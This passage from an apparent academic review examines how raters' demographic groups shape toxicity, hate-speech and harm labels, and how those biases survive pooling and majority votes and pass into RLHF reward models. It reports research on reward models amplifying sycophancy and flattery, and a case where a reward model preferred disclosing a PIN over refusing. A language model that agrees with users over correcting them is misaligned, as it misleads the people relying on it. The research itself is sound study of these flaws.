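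The average understates the problem for the Japanese speakers. Native English raters scored them 2.11 points below a perfect score for human-likeness, while Japanese raters scored them 1.35 below, an error more than a third smaller. A company developing a voice for Japanese speakers of English would have good reason to recruit Japanese raters, although this would hardly change its scores for American voices.

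## Toxicity and safety labels from members of the group concerned

Toxicity labels closely resemble the harm labels that AI developers collect, but they usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, as judgments of the deepfake videos, voice recordings and emotional posts could. Researchers therefore can't calculate d′ or c for toxicity labels, but they can still look for a rater-by-target interaction.

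### Three pools rating the same comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of raters in the United States: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from a defunct news-comment platform. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

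The table compares each specialised pool with the control pool. The odds of a label are the chance that a rater applies it divided by the chance that the rater doesn't. A figure above 1 means the specialised pool was more likely to apply the label.

| Label | African American raters: odds relative to control | LGBTQ raters: odds relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
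| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would put the LGBTQ pool at just under 21%. The gap for threats is larger, but the pools rarely disagreed strongly about them.

The pools disagreed in both directions, so the averages understate their disagreement. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers should use specialised pools for comments that mention identity.

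The figures don't fully support that conclusion. By design, two thirds of the whole sample mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly more than would be expected by chance. Comments about race or sexuality may also divide people of every background. If half of all people would call a comment toxic and half wouldn't, two groups of five drawn from the same population would still differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Splitting the control pool in two and comparing the halves would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

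Goyal and colleagues' published regression doesn't test the interaction either, because it averages over all the comments. But every pool rated every kind of comment, and the researchers have released the individual ratings, so an analyst could still test it.

### Seeing more hate in attacks on one's own group

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) describes a dataset of comments from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. It allows a more direct comparison because it records both the raters' demographics and the groups that each comment targets, divided into 42 subgroups.

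Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used about 136,000 of its labels to ask whether raters see more hate in attacks on their own group. For each group, they took the comments that targeted it and paired the labels of raters who belonged to the group with the labels that other raters gave the same comments. The possible labels were "hate", "not hate" and "maybe". They then calculated two measures:

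Intensity = (M − L) / (M + L)

Prevalence = (M + L) / N

M counts the pairs in which the group's own member gave the more hateful label, L counts those in which the member gave the less hateful one, and N counts all pairs. If 1,000 pairs include 700 with identical labels, 180 in which the member saw more hate and 120 in which the member saw less, prevalence is 0.30, because the raters disagreed in 30% of pairs, and intensity is (180 − 120)/300, or 0.20. Intensity can be high even when disagreement is rare, so both measures are needed.

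Giorgi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between members' and outsiders' ratings for 16 of the 29 groups tested. Members saw more hate than outsiders in ten of these groups and less in six. The differences were mostly no larger than 0.25 in either direction, but were larger among transgender people, older people and Mormons. The researchers describe a mild but not universal tendency to see more hate in attacks on one's own group.

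Even this modest verdict may overstate the effect of shared membership. Older raters saw more hate than younger ones in general, so their higher ratings of attacks on older people may reflect overall strictness. Giorgi and colleagues also compared raters and targets in every combination, such as atheists rating attacks on blind people, and found significant differences in 46% of 1,950 combinations. Men, for example, saw considerably more hate in attacks on gay people than other raters did (an intensity of 0.74). The share among own-group combinations was not much higher, at 55%.

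The raters themselves also recorded whom each comment targeted. A rater who sees an attack on a group is probably more likely to name that group as the target, which could inflate the apparent own-group effect.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, dealt with the problem of general strictness by comparing each rater with themselves. Their "sensitivity" means a readiness to see hate, which is closer to a criterion than to d′. The raters had answered ten questions about each comment, for example how disrespectful or violent it was. The researchers modelled the choice between one rating on a question's scale, k, and the next one down:

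ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is (genocide is more extreme than insult), α is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and τ is the difficulty of reaching rating k. Sachdeva and colleagues estimated each rater's α once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. The difference shows which attacks the rater judges more severely.

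They could do this for 4,276 raters. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the higher rating were 1.42 times as great when a comment targeted Black people rather than white people, while the typical white rater's were 0.97 times as great. If both raters had an even chance of choosing the higher rating for a comment attacking white people, then for an equally hateful comment attacking Black people, the Black rater's chance would be 59% and the white rater's 49%.

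This is a rater-by-target interaction, and the best evidence of one in hate-speech labels. If a rater were equally strict about both kinds of comment, that strictness would cancel out. The corpus's hate score makes a common correction for each rater's overall leniency, as *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains, but that correction doesn't remove extra strictness about attacks on one particular group.

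Raters varied widely around the medians. Both groups included people who judged attacks on the other group more severely. Most raters showed no significant difference, but with only about 17 comments each, few could have shown one. Liberals and conservatives also differed clearly in which attacks they judged more severely, as did religious and non-religious raters. Giorgi and colleagues used the same corpus, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

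### Harm in generated images

The comments in these datasets were written by people, whereas *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of AI outputs. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images from text-to-image models, each with its prompt. The images come from a public challenge to make such models produce unsafe pictures. The researchers favoured images on which earlier safety raters had disagreed, so disagreement in DIVE is probably greater than it would be for ordinary outputs.

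Rastogi and colleagues recruited an unusually balanced pool of raters. They combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups (Black, White, Latino, South Asian and East Asian) into 30 categories, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After they excluded careless raters, 637 remained. Each rater saw about 50 images and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

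The table shows how often a rater drawn from the first group would give a higher score than a rater drawn from the second. A figure of 0.50 means no difference between the groups.

| Comparison | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Youngest above oldest age group | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Black raters agreed with each other about 12% more than they agreed with everyone else, and the youngest Black raters 39% more. Agreement across all raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

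Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see whether such differences would change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from all the other raters, then counted the images that one panel would usually flag as unsafe and the other would usually pass. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that their comparison panels passed, while White panels passed 17 that their comparison panels flagged.

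These counts amount to 4% to 6% of the bias images. Repeating the draw 100 times may make them look more stable than they are. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeatedly drawing five of them mostly reproduces the views of the same six people. The pattern across groups is harder to attribute to noise, since three minority groups flagged more bias than other raters, while White raters flagged less.

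DIVE can't yet be used to test whether raters judge images of their own group differently. Its labels name the attribute at issue, such as religion or gender, but not the group in the picture. For example, an image made from the prompt "muslim drinking" is labeled as bias about religion. The researchers grouped raters only by ethnicity, age and gender, so they couldn't compare Muslim raters with the rest. The higher ratings from Black raters could therefore reflect a general view of harmful images, a response to images of Black people, or both. An analyst could test this for ethnicity and gender by recording which groups appear in each image and rerunning the comparison.

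### How much a rater's group predicts

All these gaps are small compared with the differences between individual raters. If harm scores were normally distributed, a figure of 0.57 would mean that whether a rater was Black or White explained about 1.5% of the variation in scores. Some researchers doubt that demographics add anything once a model has information about the individual rater.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual raters' toxicity labels, using about 112,000 labels from 5,002 raters. The basic model learned each rater's habits from that person's own labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third kept this component but assigned raters to groups at random, to show whether any improvement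 came from the demographic information or from the larger model.

Using raters' real groups improved the model's accuracy no more than using random ones. For women's labels, the basic model scored 62.2 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the model with shuffled groups 62.4. No difference was significant for any group. Orlikowski and colleagues connect this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, even if white raters label African American English as toxic more often on average, a particular white rater may not.

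Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language to find which features of raters and texts predict ratings. Their model gave each rater a general level of strictness and each text a general level of severity, and it pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero so that only the clearest remained. In two of the datasets, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no demographic characteristic or attitude of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from the wording, such as slurs and negative language.

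Some rater characteristics affected ratings only in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women tended to give higher ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women. One apparent effect was an accident of sampling, because Hindu raters happened to receive many comments full of slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues described the texts by their wording rather than by the group they attacked, so they did not directly test whether raters judge attacks on their own group differently.

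*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about using demographics to predict ratings. Its model uses the rater's demographics to help choose which subnetworks process each item. On the dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues had sampled, the model predicted ratings better than five competing systems for every demographic group. It did worse on a set of safety ratings in which demographics had little influence.

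The two results may be compatible. Orlikowski and colleagues' model had already seen labels from everyone whose ratings it predicted, whereas only 40% of raters in Xu and colleagues' toxicity experiment appeared in both training and testing. A person's group is a reasonable basis for guessing their ratings when nothing else is known about them, but it becomes less useful once some of their own ratings are available. Xu and colleagues' model also differed in design from the models it was compared with, so its success can't be attributed to demographics alone, and the shuffled groups are a cleaner test of whether demographics help.

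How much demographics matter also depends on the task. In their review of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens report that demographics do not consistently explain differences between raters on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words are similar. They also cite work in which raters' moral values mattered more than where the raters came from, even for judgments of offensive language.

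### Small averages and particular items

A small average effect can still change the verdict on items that concern a particular group. Suppose that 2% of a dataset is about group Y, that 60% of Y raters and 40% of other raters call those items harmful, and that the groups agree about everything else. The gap between the groups is then only 0.4 percentage points across the whole dataset. Even within the 2%, group membership explains 4% of the variation in labels if half the raters are from group Y. Yet a five-person panel of Y raters would label one of these items harmful by majority vote 68% of the time, compared with 32% for a panel of other raters.

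Orlikowski and colleagues accept part of this reply. Their dataset used a broad notion of toxicity, and they would expect demographics to help more if the comments often discussed the modelled groups. They did not model race. Their finding is therefore good evidence against using demographics to predict an individual's labels, but weak evidence about how people rate comments that attack their own group.

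Goyal and colleagues give examples of comments on which rater groups disagreed sharply. All five control raters called a sarcastic remark about the media's treatment of a white gunman toxic, and no African American rater did. The opposite happened with a comment that stressed that a killer was black and the victims were white. But these examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences. If the whole population were evenly split on 5,000 of the 25,500 comments, chance alone would produce about ten unanimous splits between any two pools. New raters from the same groups would have to judge the selected comments to confirm that such gaps are real.

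The interaction that Sachdeva and colleagues found doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from all the comments about Black and white people. Its size also roughly fits the reply's argument, because a difference of ten percentage points in a close decision is too small to identify a rater's race but large enough to change some majorities.

### What the raters may be responding to

Most of this evidence fits differences in raters' stakes or standards better than differences in perception. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a blunt racial insult that more than 50 people rated. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white raters did, but the two groups gave it similar ratings for violence. The comment was hard to misread, so the groups seem to have understood it alike but judged its seriousness differently.

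DIVE asked raters how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The gaps between women and men and between Black and White raters were less than half as large on the second question. If White raters had simply failed to notice something in the images, that should have affected both answers. Many apparently recognised that an image could upset other people without being upset themselves. But the second question didn't specify which others, so some raters may have been thinking of people like themselves.

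Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' political attitudes, which have no obvious connection with how well someone perceives another group. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with raters' beliefs as well as their identities. According to Maurer and colleagues, the study's more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but rated African American English as more toxic.

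*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that raters' readiness to see harm can change within minutes. In the experiment, 104 people rated deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. These participants found the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did, but did not rate them as significantly more harmful (p = 0.61). A sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

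Participants who first had a short conversation with an AI system about their own experiences gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 among those who went straight to the posts. The increase also appeared among people without direct experience of the topic, so their lower ratings did not come from a fixed inability to see the harm. But Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may have hinted at what the researchers wanted to hear.

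Differences in knowledge probably explain some disagreements. Four of five control raters in Goyal and colleagues' study called the sentence "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. The sentence reads as sympathetic, and the control raters may have reacted to the word "gay" or missed the context. *Variationist* (2024) suggests that straight raters of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus may sometimes have treated one term as a sign of hate, while other raters paid more attention to how people used it. Errors like these would support premise 2, but the evidence for them so far is only selected examples and suggestions.

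Hate-speech labels therefore show a mild rater-by-target interaction, but they do not show that raters perceive their own group more accurately. A researcher could separate raters' understanding from their standards by asking them what the writer meant, which the writer can confirm, and whether the comment is acceptable. The results would support premise 2 only if outsiders were less accurate than group members about what the writer meant.

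## What pooling and training do to errors linked to rater groups

Premise 3 is that combining many raters' labels does not remove the own-group advantage. Errors cancel when raters err equally in opposite directions. Errors linked to a rater's group cancel only if the groups balance in the right way, and some do not cancel even then.

The following example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates from real raters, to show how much of a group-linked error can survive pooling and training. Group A supplies 80% of the raters and group B 20%. A randomly chosen rater labels each pair of outputs, and each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The dataset is large enough that chance has no effect, and the reward model can learn a separate score gap for each kind of pair.

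### Lower sensitivity to the other group's material

Suppose one output is better than another by a true reward gap of 1. Raters who share a group with the target respond to the whole gap (a slope of 1), so they choose the better output with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Other raters notice only half of it (a slope of 0.5) and choose the better output with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622. On group-B material, the pool's preference and the gap that the reward model learns are:

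P = 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.644

gap = ln(0.644 / 0.356) = 0.59

On group-A material, the same calculation gives a preference of 0.709 and a gap of 0.89. The reward model is therefore worse at separating good outputs from bad ones when the material concerns the minority, even though no rater is hostile to anyone. The table shows how the learned gap depends on the pool.

| Share of raters from group A | Learned gap, group-A material | Learned gap, group-B material |
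|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Hiring more raters from the same pool does not remove the own-group effect. Ten times as many labels would make the estimate of 0.644 more precise, but the figure without the effect would be 0.731. A balanced pool treats the two groups equally, but partly by making the reward model worse on group-A material.

The reward model still ranks the better output first in every row. It can rank the worse output first if raters also favor that output for another reason. Suppose all raters also prefer longer answers, by 0.7 on the same scale, and the worse output is longer. Then 55% of the 80/20 pool still choose the better output on group-A material, but only 47.5% do on group-B material, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse output there.

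### A tilt towards one's own group's style

Suppose that two outputs are equally good, but one is in group A's style and the other in group B's. Raters prefer their own group's style by 0.3 log-odds, so they choose it 57.4% of the time. In the 80/20 pool, the A-style output wins 0.8 × 0.574 + 0.2 × 0.426 = 54.5% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.18 log-odds higher. In a 50/50 pool, the two groups' preferences cancel, and the reward model learns to score both outputs equally.

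If all raters lean by 0.3 towards the same kind of output, the reward model learns a tilt of 0.3 from any mix of them. A preference for answers that agree with the user may be such a tilt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a reward model learns this preference. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can make the reward model favour agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the direction of the learned tilt depends on the average log-odds across those pairs.

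This average can differ from a count of wins. Suppose A-style outputs win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth. Their average log-odds are about −0.11, so the reward model would score them lower on average.

### What a majority vote changes

Dataset builders often collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority label. The next table compares the gaps a reward model would learn from individual labels with those it would learn from the majority labels of five randomly drawn raters.

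| What the learned gap represents | Individual labels | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Better over worse output, group-A material, 80/20 pool | 0.89 | 1.73 |
| Better over worse output, group-B material, 80/20 pool | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| A style over equally good B style, 80/20 pool | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| A style over equally good B style, 50/50 pool | 0 | 0 |

When raters are close to indifferent, a majority vote of five raters multiplies any small gap in their preferences by about 1.9, and a vote of 25 by about 4. This applies both to gaps caused by bias and to gaps that reflect real quality, so the bias grows in absolute terms but stays about the same size relative to quality.

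Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a general version of this for a simplified model. The scale of a classifier fitted to majority labels grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labels per item, while a classifier fitted to all the individual labels keeps the right scale. They also find that majority voting holds up better when the assumed formula describes the raters badly. But they assume that all raters share one underlying standard, so the proof does not cover differences between groups.

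Stretched scores make a model overconfident about disputed items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where the raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive", the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong. A version that modelled individual raters had an average confidence of 0.50 on its errors, though it made slightly more of them. The study counted the majority label as correct, had no information about the raters' groups and did not test reward models, so it shows only that majority labels can hide disagreement from a model.

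*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a model of each demographic group's safety judgments and found that most groups had rules for flagging items that the majority had labelled safe. A model trained only on the majority labels would not learn those rules.

### Majority verdicts with a right answer

Majority voting can remove errors when the question has a right answer and most raters find it. The next table applies the invented voice figures from earlier to an 80/20 rater pool. In those figures, raters wrongly reject 20% of real speakers from their own group and 35% of real speakers from the other group. The calculation assumes that raters err independently.

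| Raters per clip | Real group-A speakers rejected | Real group-B speakers rejected | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 9 |
| 5 | 8.4% | 19.1% | 10.7 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.8 |

A vote of five lowers both error rates but slightly widens the difference between the groups. A vote of 25 nearly eliminates the errors, but most of the remaining ones still affect group B.

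In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove results that fit this pattern. They measure bias as the difference in how often two groups' items receive a given label. For small crowds whose raters are all biased in the same direction, the paper's upper limit on the majority vote's bias grows with the square root of the number of raters. In large crowds, the majority vote converges on the right answers if there are enough reliable raters to make up for the unreliable ones. In the worst case, where the unreliable raters are always wrong and the reliable ones are right 70% of the time, more than 71% of the crowd must be reliable.

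Majority voting can fail even when raters are reliable on average, because some items may mislead most of the pool. Suppose that 60% of group-A raters and 20% of group-B raters call real speakers with a particular accent fake. In the 80/20 pool, 52% of raters are then wrong about these speakers. Adding raters would make the mistake more likely. A panel of 101 deciding by majority vote would reject a real speaker with that accent about 66% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 would do so about 90% of the time.

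### Strong objections count for one click

When some raters feel strongly, pooling can also lose the strength of their objections, because each comparison records only which output a rater chose. Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer an output, with log-odds of 0.6, and 20% strongly object to it, with log-odds of −4. The average of their log-odds is −0.32, which would count against the output. But the output wins 52% of the pooled choices, so the reward model learns a small preference for it, with log-odds of 0.08.

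Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no number of anonymous labels is enough to recover the average reward. The theorem matters most for judgments of harm, where a small group may have much more at stake than others. For the small tilts and perceptual losses in the earlier examples, the learned gaps nearly equal the averages.

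*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on mixed raters ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the dataset and how often each appears. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups of raters and three possible answers, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

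### Raters who err together

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, if a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose preferences have shifted by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, even if every rater judges independently. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, for example, it moves from 0.50 to 0.53. In the 80/20 pool, group A's leaning adds about 0.060 to the A-style output's share and group B's subtracts about 0.015, which gives the 54.5% calculated above.

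Correlation between raters causes a different problem, because it reduces how much information their labels contain. For clusters of n raters, the loss is given by the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike labels are within a cluster than across clusters. With clusters of 200 raters and a ρ of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

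Correlation makes the average shift harder to detect without changing its size. If 1,000 independent raters each gave one label, a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 would be about 1.9 standard errors. With an effective sample of 48, the same shift would be only about 0.4 standard errors, and an auditor could easily mistake it for noise.

Checking agreement between raters would not reveal much either. In the style-tilt example, two raters from the same group agree 51.1% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48.9%. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the majority would remove slightly more of group B and strengthen the tilt. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same pool would also miss the tilt, because those labels share it.

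The paper is about raters' stress, not their group, and it proposes an audit without reporting results. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model from successive training stages and measure the emotional style of the replies. Even a positive result would not show that the raters' state had caused the style. Showing this would require controlled experiments or companies' private records of individual raters. No one has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters either, so the figure of 48 is an illustration.

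Public data are of little help because, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets keep several people's separate labels for the same item. MultiPref keeps separate labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons. But PRISM assigns each conversation to only one person, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the raters.

### How a weak pattern can become a strong one

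So far, the reward model has reproduced the pool's preferences exactly, but real reward models can exaggerate them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the pairs.

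Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon was chosen in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it. The researchers suggest that the reward models turned slight imbalances like this into strong preferences.

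Three details weaken that conclusion. The correlations come from the rewritten pairs, not the training data, and the people who judged those pairs were recruited separately. For length, flattery and vagueness, the training labels showed about the same correlations as the new judgments, so the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models differed from people. The researchers also counted only which score in each pair was higher and ignored the size of the difference, which may account for some of the apparent exaggeration. In the 80/20 example, people choose the A-style output 54.5% of the time, but a reward model that has learned this preference perfectly scores that output higher every time.

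Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence from an experiment that changed the training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, they removed every pair containing lists from a dataset, then added a few pairs in which the answer with a list always won. They tested the reward models on answers that were identical except for the list.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | How often the reward model preferred the list |
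|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The original dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is only about 100 pairs. The rest of the data did not dilute the preference for lists because it contained no lists. Similarly, a bias about a minority's dialect could persist in a dataset that rarely contains the dialect. But the added pairs favoured lists every time, whereas a group's bias might change only a few choices in a hundred. The experiment shows that a rare pattern can matter, but it doesn't show that a weak one will have the same effect.

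Length is a weaker, naturally occurring pattern. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets, and reward models trained on such data developed a strong preference for length. Their unmodified reward model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. Reweighting the training pairs, without any new labels, raised the second figure to 56.6%, so the bias depended at least partly on the data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist across five strong reward models, including the best available.

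### When the bias vanishes, persists or grows

A tilt vanishes when the groups lean in opposite directions and their leanings, weighted by each group's share of the pool, cancel out. If the groups have equal numbers of raters, this happens only when both lean equally strongly. If group A leaned by 0.3 one way and group B by 0.6 the other way, the tilt would vanish if about two thirds of the raters came from group A.

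If two groups of raters are biased in the same direction, no mix of them removes the bias, even if one group is less biased. In Onda and colleagues' study, the human-likeness penalty for a Japanese accent was 1.06 points among native English raters and 0.35 among Japanese raters. An evenly split pool would still mark the speakers down by about 0.7 points, and recruiting more Japanese raters could reduce the penalty only to 0.35.

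Lower sensitivity persists in every mixed pool that supplies individual labels, because both groups' errors shrink the learned gap. If the question has a right answer, majority votes by large panels can overcome lower sensitivity, but only on items where the average rater does better than chance and raters' errors are largely independent. Premise 3 therefore holds under common conditions, but not for every kind of error or every way of combining labels.

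The bias can grow again when a developer trains a language model against the reward model. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a λ of 0.1, a tilt of 0.18 toward A's style multiplies the odds of that style by about six, so a model that started out using the two equally good styles equally often would end up using A's style 86% of the time.

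Lower sensitivity has a smaller effect under the same assumptions. If the true gap between two outputs is 0.1, the language model would choose the better one 71% of the time on group-A material and 65% on group-B material. If the gap is 1, it would almost always choose the better one for both groups.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of a reward model's bias predicts the effect of selecting replies with high scores. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

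## Group-linked biases measured in trained reward models

Premise 4 is that reward models reproduce the errors that remain in the combined labels. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same outputs and change only the raters. Researchers have more often audited finished reward models for differences in how they score material linked to different groups. In most audits, they had no record of who rated the training data, so a difference could come from the raters, the mix of material they saw, or the base model (the pretrained model that a developer turns into a reward model).

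### Answers in African American Language

Mire and colleagues audited 17 public reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), also called African American Vernacular English. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English (WME), the variety usually treated as standard in the United States. They mainly used RewardBench, a set of prompts each paired with a better and a worse answer. They removed prompts with code, which left 1,843. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAL, applying ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling words as speakers pronounce them.

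All 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME). The drop averaged four percentage points, ranged from one to seven, and was statistically significant for 12 models. One of the most accurate models fell from 89% to 85%, which raised its error rate by more than a third. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, another model scored a refusal highest in WME but the answer "1234" highest in AAL.

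Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the models gave the same answer in AAL and in WME. Every model scored the WME version higher, with effect sizes (d) from 0.44 to 1.03. This held even when the prompt was in AAL, so a chatbot trained with these scores would tend to answer AAL speakers in WME.

The result was different for texts written by people. On 2,365 pairs of AAL texts and WME equivalents, mostly from Twitter, six models significantly favoured WME, nine favoured AAL and two favoured neither. These texts came without prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers, so the scores may be weak evidence about normal use. The software's texts, however, include spellings such as "deh owner of deh device", and AAL speakers had rated the spelling rules' output at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that marks down misspellings would score such texts lower even if it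 had no bias against AAL as people write it.

The accuracy drop could mean that raters understood AAL less well than WME, or only that the reward models were trained on little AAL. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public training data of 13 models and found almost no AAL. If the classifier was right, raters had few chances to misjudge AAL. Two of the models with significant drops, of five and six points, were trained on preferences from versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. Human raters could have caused those drops only indirectly, through what GPT-4 had learned from people.

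Nobody rated the AAL versions either. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer in WME remained better in AAL, which is reasonable if the rewriting software preserved the meaning.

### Whose opinions the scores match

Opinion surveys allow a comparison with many more groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every possible answer to survey questions, then turned the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

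P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Elle scored how closely these percentages matched the answers of different demographic groups, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The score depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies, the score for all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models.

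The models were more consistent in which groups they matched best. On questions from American opinion polls, their rankings of 60 groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The raters' own opinions do not obviously explain this pattern, since most raters in the two best-documented pools had degrees, but Elle had no information about who rated these models' training data.

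With this method, the scale of a model's scores also affects which group it appears to match, even when the answer it prefers stays the same. Suppose a divided group prefers answer A to answer B by 55% to 45%, and a more united group prefers A by 80% to 20%. A reward model that scores A higher by 0.2 would match the divided group perfectly and the united group at 0.75. A reward model that scores A higher by 2 would match the divided group at 0.67 and the united group at 0.92. If several models have closely spaced scores, they will all seem to match whichever groups are most divided, which could explain some of the agreement between their rankings.

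Results on Elle's stereotype tests also varied by model. Given a sentence about a member of a group, two models tended to score a stereotyped continuation highest, while several others showed no such preference. On a separate set of questions, all seven models were less accurate on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. These tests measure what a model associates with a group, and a model could learn such associations from ordinary web text before any rater was involved.

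### Agreement with different groups of users

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with people's choices between actual chatbot replies. It uses PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 participants who reported their age, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. The paper splits each participant's ranking of replies into pairs and counts how often a reward model puts the pair in the same order. The table gives the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, averaged over nine reward models.

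| Characteristic | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 5.9 | 8 of 9 |
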